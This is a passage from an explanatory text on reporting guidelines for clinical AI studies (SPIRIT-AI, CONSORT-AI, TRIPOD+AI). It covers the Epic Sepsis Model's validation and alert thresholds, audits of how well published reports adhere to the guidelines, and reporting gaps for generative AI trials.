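If the trial scans patients before randomising them, a patient whose scan fails the standard set under item 10 (ii) does not enter the trial, and her doctors treat her as usual. The protocol should already state what that standard is and who checks it, when and how.

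If the trial randomises patients first, she is already a participant, and item 11a (iii) applies. The protocol should state who checks the scan and what happens to her care, such as a repeat scan within two days or a reading by a radiologist without AI. Leaving her out at this stage would exclude her from the analysis, which authors need to explain in their statistical methods.

Such exclusions can distort the results. In this invented trial, each group has 500 patients, 50 of whom have cancer.

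| Cancers found | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Scans the software can read | 36 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Scans the software cannot read | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| All scans | 40 of 50 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |

If the researchers drop the unreadable scans from the AI group only, AI appears to find 90% of cancers, compared with 80% without it. A radiologist can sometimes use a scan that the software cannot, which is one reason to report how the comparison group handles poor input too, as Cruz Rivera and colleagues advise.

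Screening out poor scans before randomisation avoids this imbalance, but the trial then provides no evidence about patients who cannot keep still, and a hospital that adopts the system will still have to scan them. Authors should therefore report how many patients they excluded because of poor scans, and whether the scan-quality standard after randomisation differs from the one for entry.

TRIPOD+AI 27a is the counterpart of 11a (iii) for a model in routine use. Authors sometimes respond to it by describing how they handled missing data in the study, which belongs under item 11. Researchers can fill gaps using patterns across thousands of records, but a nurse with one patient and no blood result needs a rule that works at the bedside. According to the guidance, authors should also test any such rule.

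### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to many US hospitals. In 2018 it released a sepsis model that repeatedly gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. Its developers built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

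Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, chose 6. Karandeep Singh, a researcher at the university, explains in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score reflects the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. By his account, the hospital's alerts started at a 6% chance.

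In June 2021, Singh and his colleagues published an external validation of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these hospitalisations, about 7%. NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, reports that the model missed 1,709 cases at a score of 6 or more, which gives a sensitivity of 33%. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The model generated alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients, and staff would have had to assess about eight of these patients to find one with sepsis.

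The c statistic was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation. Singh attributes the gap mainly to the definition of sepsis. He explains in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when clinicians intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model had in effect learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. The Michigan team instead used criteria close to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

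Epic disputed the findings. In a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company called the configuration hypothetical and said the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital does before using the model. A low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one.

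Epic was right that the threshold depends on the user, and a suggested range of 5 to 8 is incomplete unless it specifies the user. But Michigan was using 6, and a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms while missing more cases. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. Those patients were 7% of the 2,552 cases, a percentage the researchers had cited as evidence that the model added little.

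A later study at Michigan shows how much the results depend on which scores researchers count. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) analysed 77,582 hospitalisations with the threshold fixed at 6.

| Scores counted | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | c statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 79% | 16% | 0.87 |
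| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 38% | 8% | 0.62 |
| Only those before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 20% | 5% | 0.47 |

A c statistic of 0.5 is no better than chance. In 85% of cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the sepsis criteria, so many of the model's correct alerts would have given them little new information.

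Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses a different type of algorithm and can be fine-tuned. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, which it describes as the best definition for the new model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review).

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) is the largest test of version 2. Wong, Currey and colleagues studied 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had fine-tuned the model. Version 2 was better than version 1 at every site, with c statistics of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. To compare sites, they found the score at which the model detected 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

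| Health system | Score for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases without a usable score | Share of all sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory | 37 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Epic recommends disregarding scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. A hospital with slow blood tests will get less warning than it would expect from the 60% figure. TRIPOD+AI item 27a is meant to get this kind of information reported.

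In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained version 2 of the model at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all patients but 18 for those admitted through the emergency department. The paper is also a good example of reporting conditions, because Dutta and colleagues state that the model's version, training parameters and calibration did not change during the study, and that the model treated a missing oxygen record as meaning the patient was breathing room air.

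Hospitals can also change performance through their alert settings. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 without fine-tuning at Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25. Sensitivity was 62%, but there were six false alerts for every true one, and 24 for every true one when they assessed predictions hour by hour. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one lowered the hour-by-hour c statistic from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later correct ones. Wong and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the number of alerts, but hospitals should first test how it affects performance.

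### Which items would have exposed the problem

Epic released version 1 before either guideline existed, and neither applies to a company's internal documentation. But a paper or protocol that followed them would have revealed some of the model's weaknesses.

| Weakness of version 1 | Relevant item | Would it have exposed the weakness? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing codes and treatment defined the outcome | TRIPOD+AI 8a when developing the model, 16 when evaluating it | Yes |
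| Orders for antibiotics were among the predictors | TRIPOD+AI 9b and 22 | Yes |
| The data came from only three health systems | TRIPOD+AI 16 | In part: it shows a difference but not its effect |
| Outsiders could not freely inspect the model | TRIPOD+AI 22, SPIRIT-AI 29 | Yes, but a statement of the restriction is enough to comply |
| The model missed two-thirds of cases at Michigan | SPIRIT-AI 22 | Only if a trial had looked for missed cases |

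The first two rows matter most because they would have given a hospital reason to doubt the published accuracy before buying the model. Epic said that customers' administrators could see the full formula and inputs. That helps a hospital that already has the software, but it doesn't help an independent researcher.

The items on version and input quality, 10 (ii) and 11a (i) to (iii), would have helped little. Michigan could have reported the version and the handling of missing data perfectly and still had a model that missed 67% of cases. That figure came from testing the model on Michigan's own patients, and no one could have predicted it from a checklist item.

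### What an update does to a threshold

If a hospital moved from version 1 to version 2 and kept its threshold of 6, its alarm would have behaved very differently. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, a quarter of hospitalisations reached a score of at least 13, so a threshold of 6 would have flagged more than a quarter, while the suggested threshold of 25 flagged about 14%. This mistake could easily occur, since Wong and colleagues report that 95 healthcare organisations were using version 2 in August 2025 and more than 100 still had version 1.

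The effect of an update depends partly on how the hospital chose its threshold. If both versions give well-calibrated probabilities, a threshold derived from harms and benefits can stay the same, although the numbers of alerts and missed cases may change. Version 2 scores are not probabilities, as Dutta and colleagues point out, so each site has to set its threshold again after retraining.

A statistically chosen threshold may fail even when the predicted probabilities are sound. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside warning system whose developers applied a fixed threshold of 0.72 to recalibrated scores in a new group of patients. Almost no scores reached the threshold, although the model still ranked patients well and its calibration was intact.

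Authors who update a model during an evaluation report the method under TRIPOD+AI item 12f and the updated model's performance under item 24. Neither item mentions the threshold, so authors should also state whether they kept it and give the share of patients above it before and after the update. In a trial, it is simplest to freeze the version until the last patient has finished. If a safety fix makes that impossible, the protocol should explain how the analysis will separate patients before and after the change.

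The patients a model is used on can change even if its software is frozen. Alerts from the Epic model rose sharply across 24 US hospitals at the start of the covid-19 pandemic, even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

Systems that keep learning after release are harder still to report, because they may have no fixed version. SPIRIT-AI does not cover them. Cruz Rivera and colleagues planned to revisit the subject in later editions, and meanwhile called for a record of every software change and for monitoring after release. A protocol for such a system could require a saved copy of the model at each update and a log linking every output to the copy that produced it. It could also limit the share of patients flagged and, if that limit is exceeded, stop the learning until somebody has checked the threshold.

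The new training data may also reflect the system's own alerts. Hospitals usually identify Sepsis-3 cases in their records partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, and Wong and colleagues warn that alerts may prompt doctors to place those orders. If a model is retrained on such records, some of its false alarms could count as correct predictions, which would raise its measured accuracy without benefiting patients.

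## Checking a report for compliance, and how published studies score

Adherence, which some studies call concordance, is the share of applicable checklist items, or parts of items, that a report satisfies. It depends on both the report's content and how strictly the reviewer reads each item. For example, the CONSORT-AI item on how outputs contribute to decisions scored 100% in one audit of AI trials and 51% in another.

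### Scoring a prediction model paper

In 2019, Heus, Damen and colleagues published a scoring form for the original TRIPOD checklist in *Assessing adherence of prediction model reports to the TRIPOD guideline*, so that researchers could compare adherence across years and medical fields. De Kanter, Kaul and colleagues updated the form for the new guideline in *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*, which appeared online in December 2025. Their tool divides 37 main items into 136 elements, the individual pieces of information that a reviewer looks for. The elements come from the guideline, the supplement with guidance on each item, and the separate checklist for abstracts. The tool has separate versions for papers that develop a model, evaluate one, or do both.

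The 2019 rules, which de Kanter and colleagues refined, work as follows:

1. Choose the version that matches the paper. Items that cannot apply do not count towards the total. On the 2019 form, a paper that only develops a model has at most 29 applicable items, according to *Reporting Quality of Studies Developing and Validating Melanoma Prediction Models*.
2. Mark each element as reported, not reported or not applicable. An element also counts as reported if the authors refer readers to another publication for it.
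3. Give the item 1 point if the paper reports every applicable element, and otherwise 0.
4. Add up the points and divide by the number of applicable items.

As an example, we can check an invented paper on the skin lesion model against item 15 of TRIPOD+AI, which covers the output and its thresholds. The paper has two relevant sentences: "The model outputs the probability that a lesion is a melanoma. We classified lesions with a probability of 10% or more as high risk." The elements below follow the supplement's guidance, and the tool's wording may differ.

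| Element | What the paper reports | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the output is a probability or a class | A probability, then two classes | Yes |
| The threshold for each class | 10% | Yes |
| The source of the threshold | Nothing | No |
| Why the classes make sense in the care pathway, and which decisions they inform | Nothing | No |
| How the authors calculated any uncertainty interval around a prediction | The paper gives no such intervals | Not applicable |

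The item scores 0, although the paper reports two of the four applicable elements. It would score 1 if the paper added this sentence: "We suggest excising high-risk lesions, because the dermatologists we interviewed would accept nine needless excisions to remove one melanoma."

A more lenient reviewer might check only whether the paper gives the output and the threshold, and would pass the original version. The same two sentences can therefore score 0%, 50% or 100%.

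Under all-or-nothing scoring, a paper that reports three of the four elements in every item contains 75% of the required information but scores 0%. *Artificial Intelligence in bone Metastases*, a review of 92 studies, describes a similar problem with the original TRIPOD, in which item 2 alone has 12 parts. It adds that nobody has established what an acceptable score is or how much each item matters. A paper loses as much for leaving out its funder as for leaving out its threshold. A journal reviewer will therefore help authors more by listing the missing elements than by giving them a percentage.

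Trial reports are harder to score consistently because CONSORT-AI has no validated scoring tool. Ko and colleagues had to write their own questions for their audit of trials of generative AI, and other auditors have decided for themselves what each item requires.

### Language models as scorers

Scoring a paper by hand can take hours, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the text of 41 trial reports. The models judged which of 11 CONSORT-AI items each report satisfied, and the researchers compared the answers with the ratings in an earlier systematic review.

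The best model, a version of GPT-4, matched 86.5% of the review's judgements, and the worst, a version of GPT-3.5, matched 61.9%. Agreement was lowest on the item about eligibility criteria for input data, where the six models averaged 48.8%. They averaged over 80% on the item about how outputs contribute to decisions, but the best model and the researchers picked out different passages as evidence for that item in 11 of the 41 reports.

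Luo and colleagues ran the tests in April 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced all six, so the figures are probably too low for current models. Two problems remain with any model. Accuracy alone can be misleading, because if 95% of reports satisfy an item, a model that always answers "yes" will be right 95% of the time. The human ratings are also uncertain. When Luo and colleagues scored the same reports themselves, their agreement with the earlier review was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.65 (0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The best model's accuracy fell to 81.6% when measured against these new ratings.

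A sensible use is to have the model quote the passage that supports each "yes" and have a person check the quotations. This suits elements such as the software version, which is either in the text or not. A clinician should judge whether a nurse could follow the instructions for a high score.

### How AI trials and their protocols score

Four audits cover randomised trials of AI interventions.

The first study, whose overall result Ko and colleagues cite, covers 65 trial reports from the two years after CONSORT-AI came out in September 2020. Two reviewers scored each report, working with CONSORT-AI authors. Median adherence was 90% across all 51 items and 86% across the 14 items specific to AI. Only 20% of the reports satisfied the item on the algorithm's version.

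Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Concordance with SPIRIT-AI guidelines in reporting of randomized controlled trial protocols*, scored 12 published protocols for cancer trials. Median adherence was 78% for SPIRIT-AI and 82% for the general SPIRIT 2013 checklist. Three protocols satisfied every SPIRIT-AI item. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that published protocols may be better than average because they have been through peer review.

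Zhong, Zhu and Huang (2025), in *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, marked each AI item yes or no in 19 trial reports and 21 protocols. The reports satisfied 65% of the items and the protocols 68%. Trials with positive results were not reported significantly better than trials with negative ones.

Ko and colleagues scored 74 reports from 73 trials of generative AI, nearly all of them using large language models. They give results for each item but no overall median. Their figures imply that the reports satisfied 49% of applicable AI items.

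| Item | 65 trial reports, all fields | 19 trial reports, primary care | 74 trial reports, generative AI | 12 protocols, cancer | 21 protocols, primary care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use, in the title or abstract | 100% | 100% | 99% | 92% | 100% |
| Version of the system | 20% | 63% | 23% | 67% | 52% |
| Output | 100% | 79% | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| How the output contributes to decisions | 100% | 74% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
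| Access to the system or its code | 42% | 16% | 42% | 42% | 14% |

Most reports and protocols state what the AI system is for and what it produces. Far fewer identify the version, and fewer still explain what happens when the input is poor or missing. Only two of the 19 primary care reports, two of the 21 primary care protocols and none of the generative AI reports covered poor input, compared with seven of the 12 cancer protocols. A hospital that wants to copy a trial will therefore usually know what output to expect, but not under what conditions it was reliable.

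The columns may not be directly comparable because each team scored reports in its own way. On the version item, the primary care reports scored three times as high as the 65 reports from all fields. A reviewer who also requires details of earlier versions and changes during the trial will fail many reports that give a version number.

### Why the same item scores 100% and 51%

All 65 reports in the first audit met CONSORT-AI item 5 (vi), which covers how the AI's outputs contribute to decisions. Ko and colleagues thought the item applied to 68 generative AI reports, and 35 of those met it.

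The two groups of auditors must have differed in what they counted as a component of this item, since both required every component to be reported. The audit of 65 reports made one exception to that rule, but it does not affect this item. Ko and colleagues turned each "should" in the guideline's explanation into a question, including one on departures from the protocol. Only 31% of the 65 reports gave access to the full protocol, so it seems unlikely that all 65 would have passed such a question if the auditors had applied it strictly.

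The first audit counted inapplicable items as satisfied, while Ko and colleagues left them out. If they had counted their six inapplicable reports as satisfied, their figure would have risen only from 51% to 55%.

The kind of trial matters more. Ko and colleagues compared reports by intended user, and the third row below follows by subtraction.

| Intended user | Applicable reports | Satisfied the item |
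|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 23 | 23 (100%) |
| Patients and other laypeople | 38 | 6 (16%) |
| Others, or not stated | 7 | 6 (86%) |
| All | 68 | 35 (51%) |

Under the same strict rule, every report of a system for clinicians passed. This is surprisingly good, given the question about departures from the protocol. The reviewers presumably passed reports that mentioned no departures, which would make the rule less strict than it looks.

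A rough calculation can separate the two effects. Seven of the 65 trials tested chatbots, for uses such as exercise coaching and mental health. Suppose these were the only systems for laypeople, and reports passed the item at the rates Ko and colleagues found, 100% for clinicians' systems and 16% for laypeople's. Then (58 × 100% + 7 × 16%) / 65 = 91% of the reports would have passed. If all 22 trials of autonomous systems were for laypeople, about 72% would have passed. On these assumptions, the different mix of trials accounts for 20 to 39 percentage points of the gap, and the remaining 9 to 28 points are due to stricter scoring or other differences between the trials.

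The primary care audit is consistent with this. Five of its 19 trial reports failed the item, even with simple yes-or-no scoring. Six of the trials tested tools that patients used by themselves, but Zhong and colleagues do not link the failures to those trials.

Ko and colleagues think the gap between users matters because laypeople have no clinical training to help them interpret an output and so depend more on instructions. A doctor who reads "possible heart failure" knows what to do next, but a patient may not. Reports of patient-facing trials should therefore include the instructions that participants received.

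Chen and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues rated item 11a (vi) as a whole, so their 100% scores for protocols show that each protocol gave some account of how the output would be used, but not that each one named a threshold, a responsible person and a time limit. The South Korean cardiac arrest protocol, which describes an alert but doesn't specify the response, could easily pass. Scoring pathways, entry thresholds, downstream interventions and the other elements of the item separately would show what protocols leave out.

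### How prediction model papers score

Prediction model papers score much lower than trial reports. Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, scored 53 papers that each developed a covid-19 model and tested it internally and on outside data. Mean adherence was 38% for the 31 papers that used regression and 28% for the 22 that used machine learning.

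Partheniadis and colleagues scored regression papers on TRIPOD 2015 and machine learning papers on TRIPOD+AI, to avoid penalising authors for items irrelevant to their methods. Because the checklists differ, the scores do not show that machine learning papers are worse. TRIPOD+AI is more demanding, and it came out in 2024, after all 53 papers, so the 28% measures how far authors happened to satisfy a guideline they could not have used.

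| Subject | Regression, on TRIPOD 2015 | Machine learning, on TRIPOD+AI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | 90% | 23% |
| Missing data | 35% | 9% |
| Interpretation of the results | 97% | 0% |
| Risk groups (2015), or output and thresholds (2024) | 64% | 68% |
| How to use the model | 55% | No direct match |
| Intended purpose and users | No direct match | 9% |

The scores in the interpretation row depend heavily on which checklist is used. TRIPOD+AI adds fairness to that item, so a 2020 paper that discussed its results well but did not mention fairness would fail it. Nearly every regression paper passed and no machine learning paper did, a gap that is unlikely to reflect only how well the papers interpreted their results.

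The last row is more worrying. Only two of the 22 machine learning papers satisfied item 3b, on the model's purpose and users, while 15 satisfied item 15, on its output. Most of these papers explained what number the model produced but did not adequately explain who was supposed to act on it. Item 3b is new, but authors could have described a model's users without a checklist.

*Artificial Intelligence Applications for COVID-19 in Intensive Care and Emergency Settings*, a 2021 review, scored studies against a modified TRIPOD checklist. At most a quarter of the studies explained how to use the prediction model, and the median study satisfied 48% of the relevant items. The corresponding 55% in the table comes from different papers and a different version of the checklist, so the higher figure isn't evidence that reporting improved.

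*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models for intensive care patients with sepsis. It rated reporting as good overall in 41 and moderate or limited in the rest.

| What the study reported | Studies, of 75 |
|---|---|
| Discrimination (AUC or c statistic) | 64 |
| Calibration | 38 |
| A decision curve or other assessment of clinical usefulness | 37 |
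| Validation on outside data | 27 |
| Prospective evaluation | 3 |

Of the 75 studies, 41 had good reporting but only 38 reported calibration, so at least three were rated good without reporting it. Mazza and colleagues also judged 45 of the 75 to be at high risk of bias, so at least 11 were both well reported and at high risk of bias.

#### Nobody scored the threshold by itself

None of these audits measured how many papers state and justify a decision threshold. The closest figure is the 68% for item 15 in the covid-19 audit, but that item also covers the type of output and the reasons for any classification. A paper on a model that outputs only a probability can satisfy it without stating a threshold. The 64% for regression papers covers only the 14 that divided patients into risk groups, 9 of which explained how they did it.

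Mazza and colleagues report that studies gave clinically interpretable thresholds less consistently than the AUC, and that most did not clearly link thresholds to bedside decisions. They do not give a count. The audits of trials do not give one either, because the four questions that Ko and colleagues used for item 5 (vi) do not cover thresholds.

An auditor could fill this gap by checking separately whether the paper gives a threshold or a reason for having none, whether it gives the source of the threshold, and whether it names the action that follows. Separate answers would show which of these is missing, which a single score for item 15 cannot do.

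### Where the items do not fit generative AI

Low scores for generative AI trials are partly due to some authors not following the guideline. Only nine of the 74 reports declared that they had used it. But Ko and colleagues also argue that some items suit generative AI poorly and that other important details have no item, and better adherence would not solve these problems.

#### Input

CONSORT-AI assumes that researchers can check the input before the system uses it. They can check a scan's resolution, for example, or use software to detect a missing blood test. But a patient typing a question to a chatbot creates the input on the spot, and two patients with the same symptoms may describe them quite differently. Only 4% of the reports met the item on eligibility criteria for input data, 12% met the one on how the input was acquired and selected, and none met the one on poor or missing input.

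These differences in wording affect the answers. Ko and colleagues cite studies in which a language model's accuracy varied by 8% to 50% depending on how the query was optimised, and by 5% to 18% depending on the order in which the same information was presented.

They recommend revising the input items rather than dropping them. Authors can report whether users typed freely, filled in a template or had a clinician enter the information. They can also state the accepted languages, any length limit, and what users must not enter, such as details that identify a patient. If the investigators deliberately let users type whatever they liked, authors should say so.

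Some items were difficult to assess even for older kinds of AI. The auditors of the 65 trials often disagreed about whether a passage described the criteria for accepting input or how poor input was handled later. They also found the item on poor input hard to apply to AI-assisted endoscopy, where the software may discard unusable images automatically.

#### Version, prompt and settings

The name "GPT-4" does not identify a specific system, because OpenAI released several versions under it that performed differently. Companies may also update a model during a trial without announcing it. Even the model's exact version does not fully identify an intervention that also searches a hospital's documents, since a change to either the model or the search can change the answer.

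CONSORT-AI has no item for two other influences on the output. The first is the system prompt, the standing instructions developers give the model before a user types anything. It can set the reading level or forbid certain advice, yet only 20 of the 74 reports included it. The second is the model's settings, especially temperature, which controls how much the output varies. Ko and colleagues cite a simulation in which researchers submitted four emergency cases to GPT-4o 250 times at each of five temperatures. With physical examination findings included, the accuracy of the leading diagnosis fell from 100% at the lowest temperature to 89.4% at a temperature of 1. The average number of different diagnoses rose from 4.5 to 26.25.

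Ko and colleagues recommend that authors report the base model and any other components, the version and dates of use, the system prompt, the settings, and whether people used the model through a programming interface or a website, which may add hidden instructions or tools such as web search. TRIPOD-LLM and another checklist, MI-CLAIM-GEN, together already cover these details, but neither is specifically for randomised trials. Until CONSORT-AI is revised, trial investigators can use items from both.

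#### Free-text output

Nearly 95% of the reports satisfied the item on output. This item is easy to satisfy when the output is free text, because "a written answer to the patient's question" specifies the output without limiting what the answer might contain. Free text also has no threshold to report, and no author can list an action for every sentence the system might produce.

The procedure can instead define categories of answer. For a chatbot that advises patients after surgery, an invented version might read:

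> The app labels each answer as routine advice, advice to call the ward, or advice to go to the emergency department. If the answer is routine, the patient follows it and the ward takes no action. If the app advises a call, it also alerts the ward nurse, who phones the patient within two hours. If it advises emergency care, the nurse phones within 10 minutes. If the app cannot label an answer, it withholds the answer and alerts the nurse. Each day, a surgeon checks 20 randomly chosen routine answers for incorrect labels.

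The final check also helps with the item on performance errors, which 36% of the reports satisfied. The auditors of the 65 trials found it hard to define an error for AI-delivered therapy and counselling, where a bad answer may be only subtly wrong. Authors should define errors before the trial starts, for example as advice that delays urgent care.

### Do guidelines improve reporting?

Authors who say they used a guideline tend to write more complete reports. The audit of 65 trials found a clear pattern in adherence to CONSORT-AI.

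| Guideline that the authors said they used | Trials | Median adherence |
|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI | 10 | 96% |
| CONSORT 2010 only | 9 | 92% |
| CONSORT-EHEALTH, for digital health trials | 5 | 90% |
| None | 41 | 84% |

Ko and colleagues found a similar difference for generative AI. Reports that declared using CONSORT-AI satisfied 64% of applicable AI items, compared with 47% for the others.

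These associations do not show that the guideline caused the difference. Careful authors may be more likely both to look for a checklist and to write a full report, and their reports might have been almost as complete without the checklist. Experienced research teams may also choose journals that check reports more thoroughly.

The audit of 65 trials provides weak evidence of something like this. Trials in journals that required CONSORT 2010 had a median adherence of 92%, compared with 82% in other journals. They also did better on the AI items, at 86% compared with 79%. CONSORT 2010 has no AI items, so stricter editing or better-prepared authors are more plausible explanations for that second difference than the requirement itself. Only two of the 65 trials appeared in journals that required CONSORT-AI. Both scored 100%, but two trials are too few to support a conclusion.

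A report that declares CONSORT-AI still needs checking, because even where the guideline helps, it may not help with every item. After Ko and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, reports that declared it did better on only two items: the user's role in handling the input, and access to the system. Their apparent advantage on item 5 (vi) was no longer statistically significant. None of the nine reports satisfied the item on poor input, although the checklist they declared includes it.

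Adherence did not rise over time in the audit of 65 trials, and Ko and colleagues found no difference by year of publication for any item. This is weak evidence that CONSORT-AI has no effect, because the 65 reports spanned only two years, many of the trials must have started before the guideline existed, and the audit had no earlier reports for comparison. Small audits can give a misleading picture of change. Chen and colleagues mention a 2021 review that found 96% mean adherence to SPIRIT-AI in eight gastroenterology protocols, well above their own 78%. The difference could easily come from the protocols or the scorers rather than a change over time.

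A before-and-after comparison is better, and Chen and colleagues cite one for the original SPIRIT checklist, in which Gryaznov and colleagues used protocols that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved. Median adherence was 72% among 257 protocols from 2012, the year before SPIRIT came out, and 77% among 292 protocols from 2016. Because the protocols came from ethics committees, the comparison did not depend on which ones researchers chose to publish. However, the improvement was small, and other changes over those years, such as stricter requirements from funders or the committees, could explain it.

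The newer guidelines have not been tested much because enforcement has been weak. Only three of the 52 journals that published the 65 trials required or recommended CONSORT-AI, although 35 required or recommended CONSORT 2010. Enforcement has been similarly weak for prediction model studies. Of the 53 covid-19 papers that Partheniadis and colleagues scored, four appeared in journals that suggested TRIPOD. Sixteen papers reported following TRIPOD, but only seven included a completed checklist.

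The audit of the 65 trials suggests that journals' submission systems could ask authors what kind of study they are submitting and give them the right checklist. Chen and colleagues want journals to require a statement that both the protocol and the report follow SPIRIT-AI. Trials that said they used CONSORT-AI still missed many items, so journals should ask for the page on which each element appears, and someone should check that it is there.

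Journals could test this for TRIPOD+AI and SPIRIT-AI by randomly assigning manuscripts to two groups. Both groups would go through ordinary peer review, but authors in one group would also get a list of the elements missing from their manuscripts. Assessors who did not know which manuscripts had received the list would then score the published versions. Randomising would balance the groups on how careful their authors were, which none of the comparisons between authors who say they used the guideline and other authors can do.

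## Getting the information to the people who use the system

A paper that satisfies every item of TRIPOD+AI may never reach the nurse who has to act on a model's score. Collins and colleagues name end users among the people the guideline should help, but its items apply only to authors. A company that sells a model without publishing a study has no paper to check against the guideline. A hospital that installs a published model does not have to pass on the information in the paper. The nurse sees a number or a coloured icon, and the committee that chose the software may have seen only the vendor's summary.

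### Following one threshold to the bedside

Suppose a trial of the ward sepsis model goes well, a company licenses the model, and a hospital buys it. The table shows what happens to the 10% threshold at each step.

| Stage | What the reader sees | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Trial report | The nurse calls the duty doctor at 10% or more, because staff accept nine unnecessary calls for each correct one | Nothing |
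| Vendor's summary | "Supports early recognition of sepsis. Hospitals can configure the alert." | The threshold, the reason for it and the action |
| Hospital's settings | An alert at 15%, to reduce the number of alerts | The link to the trial's results |
| Nurse's screen | A red icon | The probability |
| Training slide | "Respond promptly to red icons" | Whom to call, and how soon |

Nobody in this chain has written anything false, and the hospital may be right to prefer 15%, which implies that staff accept fewer than six unnecessary calls for each correct one. But the hospital can no longer rely on the trial's figures for missed cases, and a new nurse would not know that a red icon means calling the doctor within 15 minutes.

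The people in the chain need different information. The nurse needs to know the action and the time limit, but not the reasoning behind the 10% threshold. The committee needs that reasoning, along with the model's performance at several thresholds, to decide whether to change it. The staff who install updates need to know which version the threshold applies to.

### What Epic's documents covered

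Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, examined the documentation that the vendor Epic gave customers about its models. They combined 15 reporting guidelines, including the original TRIPOD, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, into a list of 220 items. In March 2021 they collected the "model briefs" for 12 of Epic's most widely adopted models, including those for sepsis, falls, readmission and missed appointments. Two informatics experts and two clinicians scored each brief independently, and a third clinician settled disagreements.

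The median brief reported 39% of the applicable items. The results for the items closest to intended use, thresholds and instructions varied widely.

| Information | Briefs that reported it |
|---|---|
| How to use the model in clinical care | 12 of 12 |
| Who will use it | 12 of 12 |
| Sensitivity, ideally at a stated threshold | 5 of 12 |
| Specificity, ideally at a stated threshold | 1 of 12 |
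| How to fit the model into clinical workflows | 4 of 12 |
| Version of the model | 5 of 11 |
| Calibration plot | 0 of 12 |
| Directions and other materials for users | 0 of 12 |

A hospital could therefore learn what each model was for, but usually not how many cases it would miss or how staff should work with it. Even the perfect scores may be too high, because reviewers scored in the brief's favor when they were unsure, and they accepted an instruction to contact a support representative as a description of how to test a model in a new setting.

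A fuller brief did not necessarily mean a better model, either. The Epic Sepsis Model's brief reported 63% of applicable TRIPOD items, compared with an average of 52% across the 12 briefs, but the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan.

These figures are out of date, because Epic's data science team read a preprint of the study and then added confidence intervals, the handling of missing data and more detail on the algorithms to its briefs. The study also covered only one vendor, so it can't show whether others did better.

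Only four of the 12 briefs described a test on outside data, though other researchers have run some of the missing tests. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled 22 studies from 34 sites, with more than 2.3 million patients. The pooled c statistic was 0.79 for Epic's deterioration index, 0.70 for unplanned readmission and 0.65 for sepsis. Results differed greatly between studies for every model, so a hospital still needs figures from its own patients before it chooses a threshold.

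### What regulators publish

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of its review for many of the AI devices it authorises. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, note that these summaries are among the few regulatory documents that hospitals can routinely get. They suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that a summary can contain a lot of technical detail but little that helps outsiders judge whether a device is fair.

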